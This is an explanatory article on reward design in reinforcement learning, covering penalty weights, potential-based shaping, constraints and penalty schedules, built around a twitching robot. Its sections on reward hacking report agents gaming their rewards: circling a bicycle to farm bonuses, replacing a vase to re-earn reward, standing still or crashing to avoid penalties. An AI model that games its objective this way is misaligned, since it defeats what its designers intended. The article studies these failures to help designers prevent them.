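# Discouraging Unwanted Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning: Penalty Terms, Reward Shaping and Hard Constraints

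## Unwanted habits in trained agents and three ways to discourage them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act on its environment to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Engineers use the method to train robot controllers, game characters and language models. Trained agents often do their task well but also develop unwanted habits. For example, a drone's motors may oscillate many times a second, or a game character may shake and spin as it crosses a room. Such habits may only look odd, but they can also waste power and wear out machinery.

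A designer can discourage an unwanted habit in three main ways: subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the habit appears, add rewards that guide the agent's learning, or set a limit that the agent must stay within. The formulas for these methods look alike, but the methods do different things, and treating them as the same causes much confusion.

### How an agent learns

Suppose a wheeled robot must cross a room to a marked spot, and it jerks its steering left and right on the way. At each time step the robot is in a *state*, which includes its position, speed and camera image, and it picks an *action*, here a steering angle. The environment then moves to a new state, and a reward function written by the designer returns a number, such as 1 when the robot arrives and 0 at every other step. An *episode* is one attempt, from the start until the robot arrives or runs out of time. The agent's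 rule for choosing an action in each state is its *policy*. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and it often outputs probabilities for the possible actions instead of a single choice.

The agent's aim is a high *return*, the total reward over an episode with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward of 1 is worth $0.99^{15} = 0.86$ if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. Discounting therefore favours reaching rewards sooner. The best policy has the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the chance events in an episode.

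Training starts from a policy that is close to random. The agent acts, and the algorithm records what follows and adjusts the network to make actions with better outcomes more likely. Many algorithms also train a second network, the critic, to estimate the return from a given action in a given state, and they adjust the policy towards the actions with the highest estimates. The agent also has to try actions that its current policy does not favour in order to discover better ones. This is called *exploration*, and for something like a steering angle the usual method is to add random noise to the policy's output.

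### Where the twitching comes from

The simplest explanation is that the reward does not depend on whether the robot twitches. If a twitching robot and a calm one both arrive after 15 steps, both have a return of 0.86. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) points out that the standard formulation of reinforcement learning does not account for smoothness. *ZAPS-DA* (Shamass, 2026) explains that a car's inertia evens out rapid changes in the steering command, so a smooth command and a jittery one with the same average lead to nearly the same next states. The critic therefore gives the two commands nearly the same value, and training does not favour either.

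Shamass also tested how much the jitter contributed to the task, and most of it seems to have contributed nothing. In a driving simulator whose reward had no term for smoothness, a second network learned to imitate a smoothed version of the first network's commands. Steering jitter fell by a factor of 14 to 21. Success and crash rates did not differ significantly over 150 paired episodes. The second network's average reward was 6.3% lower, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

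Exploration is another source of unwanted habits. Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot neck that moves by pulling on tendons. With the standard noise, drawn afresh at every step, they had to stop early because the shaking was damaging the tendons. An engineer can switch that noise off after training, but the agent may keep what it learned under it. Their reward included a small penalty on changes of action to reduce oscillation in the final policy.

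A toy problem built by Mysore and colleagues shows that an agent can get stuck in a habit even when a calm policy would be ideal. The agent sees its distance from a goal on a line and chooses how far to move, so the right action is to move exactly that distance. The trained agents instead oscillated around the goal, pushing hard one way and then hard the other. Mysore and colleagues suggest that oscillation learned early acts as a local minimum, where small adjustments to the policy do not improve it although a much better policy exists. Another cause, which *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) emphasises, is a policy that reacts too strongly to tiny changes in the state, so that a little sensor noise is enough to make the robot jerk.

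Some unwanted habits persist because they help the agent. Suppose that twitching sweeps the robot's camera across the room and lets it find the marked spot in 15 steps, while a calm robot needs 17. The twitching robot now scores 0.86 and the calm one 0.84. Ho, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Human-Like RL* that shaking and spinning are effective ways for an agent to search for targets in 3D games. They found that in a banana-collecting game, the agent needs a minimum amount of shaking to collect bananas well.

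Abrupt control can also be optimal for a more general reason. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) considers systems in which the effect of an action grows in proportion to its size and the action itself carries no penalty. If a push to the left is useful at some moment, a harder push is more useful still, so the best action is nearly always one of the two extremes. Engineers call this bang-bang control. If the designer penalises the size of the action, doing nothing can also be best, while a penalty on the square of the size generally makes intermediate actions best. Seyde and colleagues also trained agents that could choose only between the extremes. On most of the standard simulated tasks they tried, these agents did about as well as agents with the full range of actions.

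*Athena-WBC* (2026) removed the smoothness penalties from a humanoid robot controller's reward, and the share of high-frequency movement in the controller's actions rose from 0.009 to 0.063. Its success rate by the default measure also improved. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) describes a general tendency for agents to exploit high-frequency signals to earn task reward.

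The right remedy depends on why the robot twitches. If calm and twitching policies earn the same reward, a very small penalty on twitching is enough to favour the calm policy without losing any performance. But if twitching helps the robot, reducing it also slows the robot down, and someone has to decide how much slowness is acceptable.

### Three objectives for the same robot

To discourage the habit, the designer must first measure it. A *side cost* is a number $c_t$ that the designer assigns whenever the unwanted behaviour occurs and keeps separate from the task reward $r_t$. Ho and colleagues call it a behavioural cost. For the robot, $c_t$ is 1 at every step where it reverses its steering and 0 otherwise.

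The most direct use of this number is to subtract it. The agent then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t (r_t - w\,c_t)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value and $w$ is the *penalty weight*. Suppose the twitching robot reverses its steering at each of its first ten steps. With discounting, its side cost comes to about 9.6. Its advantage over the calm robot was about 0.017, so any weight above roughly 0.0018 makes the calm policy the better one. That reversal is the whole purpose of the penalty. A designer adds a side cost in order to change which policy is best.

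*Reward shaping* also adds a term to the reward, but for another purpose. A robot that earns nothing until it arrives may wander for a very long time before it first reaches the spot by luck. The designer can help by paying it a little for each bit of progress, and the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_t + F(s_t, s_{t+1})\big)\Big],$$

where $F$ depends on the states before and after the step. The point, as *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) puts it, is to accelerate training. The designer has no wish to change what the robot should finally do, and with one particular kind of shaping can be sure of not changing it. *Potential-based shaping* gives each state a score $\Phi$, such as closeness to the goal, and pays the discounted change in that score, $F = \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$. This leaves the set of best policies exactly as it was, by a 1999 theorem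 of Ng, Harada and Russell that *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates.

One reward function can contain both shaping rewards and penalties. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) gave an agent a navigation task, with a small shaping reward for progress towards the goal and a final reward for arriving. They subtracted separately weighted penalties for not looking at a marker, standing in lava and running out of energy. The progress reward is meant to help the agent find the goal, while the penalties change which route is best.

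The third objective leaves the reward alone and puts a limit $d$ on the side cost:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

Roy and colleagues call the policies that meet the limit feasible and define the best policy as the feasible one with the highest return. A constraint therefore removes some policies without changing how the rest are ranked. With $d = 1$, the twitching policy, at 9.6, exceeds the limit, so the calm policy is best even though it is slower. A robot already under the limit gains nothing by twitching less, whereas under a penalty each twitch avoided still improves its score.

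A limit also changes which number the designer chooses. A penalty weight sets how much reward the agent loses per twitch, and the designer learns only after training how much the agent will twitch at that weight. A limit sets how much twitching is allowed. Many algorithms then find the weight during training with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that rises while the agent breaks the limit and falls while it keeps to it. A limit can also be easier to state in words. In the navigation task, Roy and colleagues wanted the agent to look at the marker 90% of the time and to avoid the lava 99% of the time.

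### Average and hard constraints

The limit in the formula above is an *average constraint*. It restricts the expected side cost, so single episodes may exceed it. If $d = 5$, for example, the robot may twitch across the room on half of its runs and drive calmly on the rest. Its average side cost is about 4.8, which is within the limit, even though every twitching run far exceeds it.

A *hard constraint* rules this out. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven ways of writing a safety limit, and some of them replace the average with a probability of one. The limit may apply to each episode as a whole,

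$$\Pr\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t \le d\Big] = 1,$$

or to each step separately, $\Pr[c_t \le d] = 1$ for every $t$. With a limit of 5 per episode, the robot may reverse its steering a few times on any run but can never make up for a bad run with a good one. With a limit of zero per step it may never reverse at all.

Whether an average or a hard limit is suitable depends on what a violation does. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, consider average limits appropriate for wear and tear or battery use, where some cost is acceptable as long as it stays low on average. For a robot working near people, where any collision is unacceptable, they argue for a limit of zero. An average limit of zero is the same as a hard limit, because a side cost is never negative and so can average zero only if the agent (with probability one) never incurs it. Their requirement applies to the finished policy.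 They assume that training takes place in simulation or another controlled setting where violations do no harm, which a designer who trains on a real robot cannot assume.

Papers use "soft constraint" to mean different things. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two ways of controlling a heat pump: minimise electricity use while keeping the room temperature within its bounds at every step, or minimise electricity use plus a weighted penalty for leaving the bounds. It calls the second form "soft-constrained", although that form has only a penalty and no limit. Wagner and colleagues use "soft constraints" for limits that apply on average.

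### Shaping, reward hacking and side effects

The term "shaping" is used even more loosely. Many engineers apply it to every term they add to a reward, including a penalty for twitching. *Hidden Symmetries and Model Reduction in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) defines it as any change to the rewards that leaves the environment's dynamics unchanged, and reserves "policy invariant reward shaping" for changes that preserve the best policies. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) classes bounded penalties for breaking a constraint as reward shaping. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), the added rewards may include penalties for stagnation, but the paper warns that they are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. The narrow sense, in which shaping must preserve the best policies, is more useful. A designer who calls a twitching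 penalty "shaping" may expect it to be harmless to the task, and one who relies on shaping in the narrow sense to stop the twitching will be disappointed.

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the reward as written while failing at what the designer wanted. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) quotes a formal test from Skalse and colleagues (2022), under which a written reward is hackable if one policy scores strictly higher than another on the written reward but strictly lower on the true reward. A robot that twitches because calm and twitching policies tie on the written reward does not meet this test. If twitching scores higher because it saves two steps, and the designer would rather have the calm robot, the reward is hackable in the formal sense, though it would be a stretch to say the robot fails at its task when it still arrives on time.

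An agent can avoid a penalty without behaving as the designer intended. The robot's side cost counts reversals of steering. A robot that still benefits from sweeping its camera around could stop reversing and drive in circles, always to the left. Its measured side cost would be zero, but the designer would still not want this behaviour. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) connects reward hacking with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The law also applies to side costs, because they are measures.

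A side cost on the agent's conduct is also different from a penalty on *side effects*, in the sense of lasting changes to the world. If the robot twitches, the twitch is over a moment later. If it knocks over a vase, the vase stays broken. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss penalties of the second sort, which have the form

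$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda\, d(s_t, b_t).$$

$R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward that the designer wrote, $b_t$ is a baseline state, often the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing, and $d$ here measures how far the actual state is from that baseline. The weight $\lambda$ plays the same role as $w$. The designer does not have to list every bad outcome in advance, but does have to choose a baseline and a distance measure, and both choices are difficult. Doing nothing, for example, is a poor baseline for a car on a motorway because the car would crash.

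The agent can also undo a change to the world. Lindner and colleagues retell the case of an agent that earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent lifts the vase, collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. A robot penalised for each twitch can't escape the penalty this way, because nothing it does later removes it.

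## Theory: why reward shaping does not remove a harmless habit

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their diagnosis that the reward function rewarded this behaviour. The agent earned reward on the part of each circle where it rode towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

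In a similar example from *Reinforcement Learning*, a designer rewards a soccer-playing agent for touching the ball. This shaping reward may itself create a habit, with the agent repeatedly touching the ball and breaking contact instead of trying to win.

### A bonus the agent can collect for ever

Klassen reduces the bicycle problem to a short chain of states leading to a goal. Each step along the chain, forwards or backwards, loses 1 point, and the final step into the goal gains 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so a bicycle that goes forward and back gains 1 point and ends where it started. Without discounting, a few hundred round trips gain more points than reaching the goal, so the agent maximises its reward by never reaching it.

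Discounting limits the harm the bonus does but does not reliably prevent it. With a discount factor of 0.99 and three forward steps before the final one, riding straight to the goal is worth about 103 points, while shuttling back and forth for ever is worth only about 51. Above a discount factor of about 0.995, shuttling is worth more, so whether the same bonus is harmful can depend on the discount factor used in training.

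The designer can fix this by subtracting as much reward for a step back as they add for a step forward. Klassen gives the states along the chain scores of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and adds the change in score to each reward. A step forward still gives a reward of 2, but a step back now gives −4. A round trip loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything.

### Why potential-based shaping cancels out

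Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this remedy works in general. It is the potential-based shaping introduced earlier, in which the score $\Phi$ is called the potential:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Whatever the potential, every policy that is best with the shaping reward is also best without it, and the other way round.

The proof needs only addition. The shaping rewards over the first three steps, with the usual discounting, are

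$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \big(\gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)\big).$$

The potential of each state in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it drops out. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Over $T$ steps it leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

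If the task never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, then $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. The total shaping reward is then $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent starts. Shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so it preserves the whole ranking of policies. As Klassen notes, near-optimal policies therefore remain near-optimal.

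*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* stresses that an agent can still collect positive shaping rewards while making no progress. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal, the robot is 10 metres away and $\gamma = 0.99$. If it stands still, it earns $0.99 \times (-10) + 10 = 0.1$ at every step. Over an infinite future, these discounted rewards add up to 10 points, the same total shaping reward it would collect by driving to the goal. Unlike the bicycle, the robot therefore gains no extra shaping reward by failing to make progress.

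The designer may even change the scores during training. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the sum still telescopes if each step adds the new state's score on arrival and subtracts the score the previous state had when the agent entered it.

### Whether other shaping rewards are safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. As *Robusta* (2021) restates it, if a shaping reward can't be written as a difference of potentials, then for some environment and task reward, no policy that is best with the shaping is best without it.

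Suppose two routes of equal length lead from the same start to the same door, and a shaping reward adds 0.3 more in total on the left-hand route than on the right. Potential-based shaping cannot produce this difference, because its total would depend only on the start and end points. If the task's own reward favours the right-hand route by 0.1, the shaped agent goes left and so takes the worse route. The same shaping reward does no harm in a task that already favours the left-hand route.

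The theorem applies to a designer who wants a guarantee without knowing the environment or the task reward, so other shaping rewards may still preserve the best policies in some tasks. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, point out that the original proof allows for any transition, including "teleportation" between distant states. They prove the same result for designers who know more, for example that the world is a grid but not where its walls are. Their proof also requires that, wherever two different next states are possible, different actions might lead to them. For a designer who knows the environment completely, more changes to the reward are safe, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which ones preserve the best policies in a given task.

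### Why the twitching survives

The twitching robot from the previous section had a return of 0.86. The calm one had the same return or, if twitching helps the search, 0.84. Potential-based shaping adds the same constant to all of these returns, so twitching still gains the robot either nothing or 0.02.

A potential based only on the robot's position does not take steering into account. If the designer adds the last steering command to the state, the shaping reward can depend on both the previous command and the new one, so it could in principle penalise a reversal.

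Suppose the potential is 0 after a left turn and $-1$ after a right turn. Switching from left to right then gives a penalty of 0.99. Switching back on the next step gives a reward of $0.99\times 0 + 1 = 1$, which is discounted to 0.99 and exactly cancels the penalty. Other potentials don't discourage switching either. For example, if the potential is 1 after either turn, every reversal gives a penalty of 0.01, but so does holding the wheel to one side.

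A designer could also put a running count of reversals into the state and subtract 0.01 from the potential for each one. Each reversal then immediately lowers the robot's reward by about 0.01, as a penalty would. However, the guarantee holds only if the potential returns to zero when the robot arrives and the episode ends. If the robot has reversed ten times, this adds 0.1 to the reward for its last step. When all rewards are discounted to the start of the episode, this addition and some tiny ones along the way exactly cancel the deductions. An ordinary penalty of 0.01 per reversal would have lowered the robot's discounted return by about 0.096, more than five times what it gains by reversing.

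The same reasoning applies to every potential, however much history the state includes, because the sum telescopes whatever the scores represent. An added reward that makes a previously best habit worse than calm behaviour changes the set of best policies, so it can't be potential-based. Breaking a tie between the two also changes that set, so potential-based shaping can't do it, although a tiny ordinary penalty can.

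Other shaping methods with the same guarantee have the same limitation. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes Generalized Reward Matching, which accepts bonuses of any form but subtracts them in full by the end of the episode. Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping computes a correction during training that keeps actions tied if they are equally good for the task. These properties are useful when the designer wants to encourage exploration, but they also mean that neither method can discourage a harmless twitch.

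Engineers who want to stop oscillation therefore use terms that are not potential-based, even when they call them shaping. *Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework* (2026) uses a shaping reward partly to suppress oscillatory steering near the goal. The paper acknowledges that its shaping terms, apart from those that reduce distance and heading error, are not strictly potential-based. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which tested potential-based shaping on a humanoid, reports that most successful work on robots has used direct shaping rewards without the guarantee of an unchanged optimal policy.

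A habit that harms the task remains suboptimal under reward shaping. For example, if twitching delays the robot, the calm policy was already better before shaping and stays better after it.

### What happens when the episode ends

The refund in the robot's last step depends on the potential of the final state. In a task that ends after $T$ steps, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ does not vanish, and its value depends on the state in which the agent finishes. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step takes back the potential the previous step added, but no step follows the last one to take back what it added. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) credits Grześ (2017) with the standard solution, setting the potential of every final state to zero.

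Failing to set the potentials of terminal states to zero can easily reverse a decision. Suppose an agent can leave a building by a door, for a reward of 1, or by a window, for a reward of 0.5, and the designer has given the door a potential of 0 and the window a potential of 2. Ignoring discounting, the window is worth 2.5 and the door 1. If both potentials are zero, the door is again the better choice.

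If the designer forgets to reset the potential on arrival for the robot with the running count, the penalty for reversals is never cancelled. Ten reversals leave a penalty of 0.1, which discounting over 15 steps reduces to 0.086. The twitching robot's return falls from 0.86 to about 0.77, below the calm robot's 0.84, so twitching is no longer best. The mistake creates a working penalty, but the shaping no longer guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same. If the potential depended only on the last command, the mistake would have less effect, since the robot could twitch all the way and finish on whichever command has the higher potential.

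Some designers leave the final potentials in place on purpose. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* does this to help the agent learn in tasks that give a reward only at the goal. If the shaping cancels out in such a task, an agent that never reaches the goal gets the same total return wherever it ends up. A leftover potential still rewards it for finishing in promising places. This may change the best policy, which the paper accepts in exchange for faster learning.

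### Shaping as a set of starting estimates

Potential-based shaping doesn't change how policies rank, but it does change what the agent tries first. Wiewiora (2003) made this precise for Q-learning in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. Q-learning stores an estimated return $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken slightly towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

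Wiewiora compares two learners. One receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but its table starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to every estimate for state $s$. Given the same experience, the error that the shaped learner corrects is

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

The other learner's table already includes the potentials, so its error contains the same $\gamma\Phi(s')$ and $-\Phi(s)$ terms. Both learners therefore make the same correction at every step, and their tables always differ by $\Phi(s)$. This difference is the same for every action in a state, so it does not affect which action has the highest estimate. The two learners therefore behave identically whether they always pick that action, sometimes pick at random, or choose with probabilities that depend on the gaps between estimates.

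For the robot with the running count, shaping is equivalent to starting with lower value estimates for states that follow many reversals. The robot will tend to avoid reversals early on, until experience corrects the estimates. If calm and twitching policies are equally good, it may settle on the calm one by chance, but the reward will not keep it there. If twitching saves two steps, a learner that explores enough will eventually discover this.

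The starting estimates also affect how long learning takes. Wiewiora warns that if they are too low, the time an agent needs to first find the goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and the environment has no randomness, the time grows only polynomially, because every untried action looks attractive. A badly chosen potential therefore doesn't change the best policy, but it can keep an agent from learning it in any reasonable time. In his slides, Klassen suggests choosing a potential close to the true value of each state. For example, in a grid where each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8, Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the remaining reward when each step loses 1 point.

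Wiewiora's result is for tabular learning and may not hold exactly for neural networks. In theory, adding a constant to the potential of every state shifts all returns equally and should make no difference. However, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* reports that Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that such a shift measurably improved the effectiveness of shaping in deep reinforcement learning. *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) notes that shaped and unshaped agents have the same optimal policy but behave differently while learning. Real training runs stop before the agent reaches that policy, so shaping might leave a robot calmer or more jittery than it would otherwise have been, and the designer cannot tell which from the theorem.

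### Turning arbitrary advice into shaping

Designers often find it easier to say which actions are good than to score states. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that was meant to work with any such advice and still preserve the best policy. One of their tests used a 20 by 20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, and the advice gave a reward of 1 for every move right or down.

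Their method learns a potential $\Phi(s,a)$ for each action in each state while the agent is learning the task. It trains the potential to satisfy

$$\Phi(s,a) = -A(s,a) + \gamma\Phi(s',a'),$$

where $A$ is the advice and $a'$ is the next action. Rearranging gives $\gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a) = A(s,a)$. Once the potential has settled, the shaping reward is simply the advice itself. This should look suspicious, because adding advice directly to the reward is what sent the bicycle round in circles.

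A potential that depends on the action shifts the estimated return of each action by a different amount, so the agent has to add $\Phi(s,a)$ back before it compares actions. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found that Harutyunyan and colleagues were wrong to consider this correction unnecessary when the potential starts at zero. The shift always equals the current potential, which does not stay at zero. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) also states that the guarantee covers only the first action of a trajectory.

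Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this on a 2 by 2 grid with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. Over 50 runs, agents using the original method did not converge to the best policy, even with more exploration. Agents that added the current potential back did converge. With good advice, however, the corrected method learned more slowly than an agent with no advice at all. Positive advice makes the potential increasingly negative, so the agent adds back a more negative number than the one that shaped its earlier rewards. This discourages the moves that the advice recommends.

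Behboudian and colleagues proposed to leave the reward unchanged and let the advice influence only the choice of actions, with a weight that falls to zero during training. With bad advice the agent still found the best policy on the small grid, and with good advice it learned faster than an unadvised agent on the large grid and in a pole-balancing task. These results make the method look slightly better than it is, because on the small grid they tuned the decay to suit the advice, fast for bad advice and slow for good, and a designer who knew in advance that the advice was bad would not use it.

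Suppose the advice is to avoid reversing the steering. The 2015 method would discourage twitching, but only because it ends up subtracting reward for each reversal, as an ordinary penalty does. The replacement would keep the robot from twitching early in training, but once the weight reached zero, the robot would learn from the task reward alone. If twitching still saved two steps, the best policy would again include it.

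## Theory: how a fixed penalty changes the best policy and how it can be gamed

An ordinary penalty can stop a harmless habit because it changes which policy is best. The size of the penalty weight decides whether the new best policy is the one the designer wants. Suppose the robot has three options. A jittery route across the room earns a task reward of 10 with 20 twitches, a smooth route earns 9.5 with 4 twitches, and standing still earns 0 with none. Leaving discounting aside, a penalty of $w$ per twitch changes their returns to

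$$10 - 20w, \qquad 9.5 - 4w, \qquad 0.$$

### The usable range of weights

The smooth route beats the jittery one when $9.5 - 4w > 10 - 20w$, so when $w > 0.5/16 \approx 0.03$. It beats standing still when $9.5 - 4w > 0$, so when $w < 9.5/4 \approx 2.4$.

| Penalty weight | Jittery route | Smooth route | Standing still | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.8 | 9.46 | 0 | Jittery |
| 0.1 | 8 | 9.1 | 0 | Smooth |
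| 1 | −10 | 5.5 | 0 | Smooth |
| 3 | −50 | −2.5 | 0 | Standing still |

The lower end of the range is the task reward the robot gives up for each twitch it avoids. The same ratio matters for limits, where it is called the shadow price. The upper end is the task reward the robot earns for each twitch it can't avoid. If the smooth route involved no twitches, the range would have no upper end, so a penalty is safest when it applies only to things the task does not require.

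Here the highest usable weight is 76 times the lowest, and within that range the weight makes no difference to the best policy. The exact weight matters more for real robots because they can choose among many gaits, and each increase may make a slightly different gait the best one. Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-legged robot to follow speed commands, with a weighted penalty on power loss. In simulation, raising that weight from 0 to 4 cut power consumption from 17.7 to 10.2 watts but increased the average speed error from 0.079 to 0.145 metres per second. Above a weight of 10, training stopped producing good policies.

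Additional penalties also narrow the range of workable weights, because they are all subtracted from the same task reward. If an energy penalty subtracts 7.5 points from each route, the smooth route has only 2 points left, and the twitching weight must stay below 0.5 instead of 2.4. Roy and colleagues report that agents ignored penalties with low weights and were distracted from the task by high ones. The researchers also found that good weights became harder to identify with each requirement they added.

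### The inaction trap

These calculations assume that the robot already knows how to cross the room. Early in training, it might succeed only one time in ten. If a failed attempt earns nothing but still involves 4 twitches, the smooth route is worth $0.95 - 4w$ on average, so standing still is better once the weight passes about 0.24. At a weight of 1, which is well inside the usable range for a trained robot, each attempt loses about 3 points on average. The robot would need to succeed on at least 42% of its attempts for trying to be better than standing still.

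The smooth route is still the best policy, but the learning algorithm adjusts the robot towards whatever currently scores better. The more the robot stands still, the less it practises, so its success rate may never reach 42%. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) calls this the inaction trap, though it uses the term mainly for penalties with no reward for success. In that case doing nothing is the best policy, so more practice would not help.

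Some training methods make the trap worse. Many systems for training language-model agents run a group of attempts at the same task and reinforce those that score above the group's average. Li and Shi point out that if every attempt fails, the reward for success is the same for all of them and their scores differ only by the penalties. The attempt that did least then scores highest. Many of these methods also divide the scores by their spread within the group. If the designer subtracts the penalty from the reward, this division cancels the penalty's weight when every attempt fails, so a tiny penalty discourages action as strongly as a large one.

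Li and Shi therefore advise penalising specific bad actions and never a lack of progress, since the easiest way to avoid unproductive steps is to take no steps. An agent can also learn to do nothing without any explicit penalty, if failure ends the episode and cuts off future reward. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) reports that a walking robot trained from scratch on stepping stones and balance beams tends to halt in front of an obstacle to avoid falling. To counter this, the paper adds a bonus for keeping the forward speed within a band around the commanded speed.

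### Raising the penalty gradually

A designer can avoid the trap by starting with a small weight and raising it as the robot improves. If both routes succeed with probability $p$, the smooth route is best for weights between about $0.03p$ and $2.4p$, so the range moves up during training. If one attempt in ten succeeds at first, the range starts at 0.003 to 0.24 and ends at 0.03 to 2.4, so a constant weight of 0.1 works throughout. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeds at first, the weight must start below 0.024 but be at least 0.03 by the end, so no constant weight works.

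Aractingi and colleagues' walking robot could satisfy several penalties by standing still, so they multiplied all the penalties by a factor that rose slowly from 0 to 1. Agents that faced the full penalties from the start kept the penalties low but followed the speed commands less well. An agent trained without penalties followed the commands but did badly on the penalty terms. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) also raises every penalty from 0 and reports that this makes training less sensitive to the exact weights.

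A fixed schedule may increase penalties faster than the robot improves. *Hold My Beer* (2025) instead adjusts the penalties on a humanoid according to how long it stays up. They start at half strength, grow by 0.01% at a time while episodes last longer than 2.1 seconds, and shrink at the same rate while episodes last less than 0.4 seconds.

Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, leave out the behavioural terms until the task reward stops improving, then phase them in. In four simulated manipulation tasks with a quarter of the reward's weight on behaviour, this two-stage training had a success rate of 97.6%, compared with 62.1% when the full reward was used from the start. For a mobile robot, the rates were 65.8% and 52.4%. They store the task and behaviour rewards separately so the algorithm can rescore old experience under the new weights, and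 found this important for stable training.

Raising the weight slowly doesn't change which policy is best at the final weight. If the robot's penalty ends up at 3, the robot still gains by giving up the smooth route it has learned. In Freitag and colleagues' manipulation tasks, success also fell at higher weights with the two-stage method. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that abrupt changes to the reward during the transition shift the values the critic is learning and may open up loopholes.

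### Ending the episode early or delaying the end

A penalty on every step gives the agent a reason to end the episode early. Suppose both routes take 50 steps, the episode times out after 200, and driving into the nearest wall ends it after 2. With a twitching weight of 0.1, the smooth route is worth 9.1. The designer then adds a penalty of 0.2 per step to make the robot hurry. The smooth route is now worth −0.9, the jittery one −2, standing still −40 and hitting the wall −0.4. Crashing is the best policy for any step penalty above about 0.19. For a beginner that succeeds one time in ten, and whose failures also last 50 steps, the threshold is only about 0.011.

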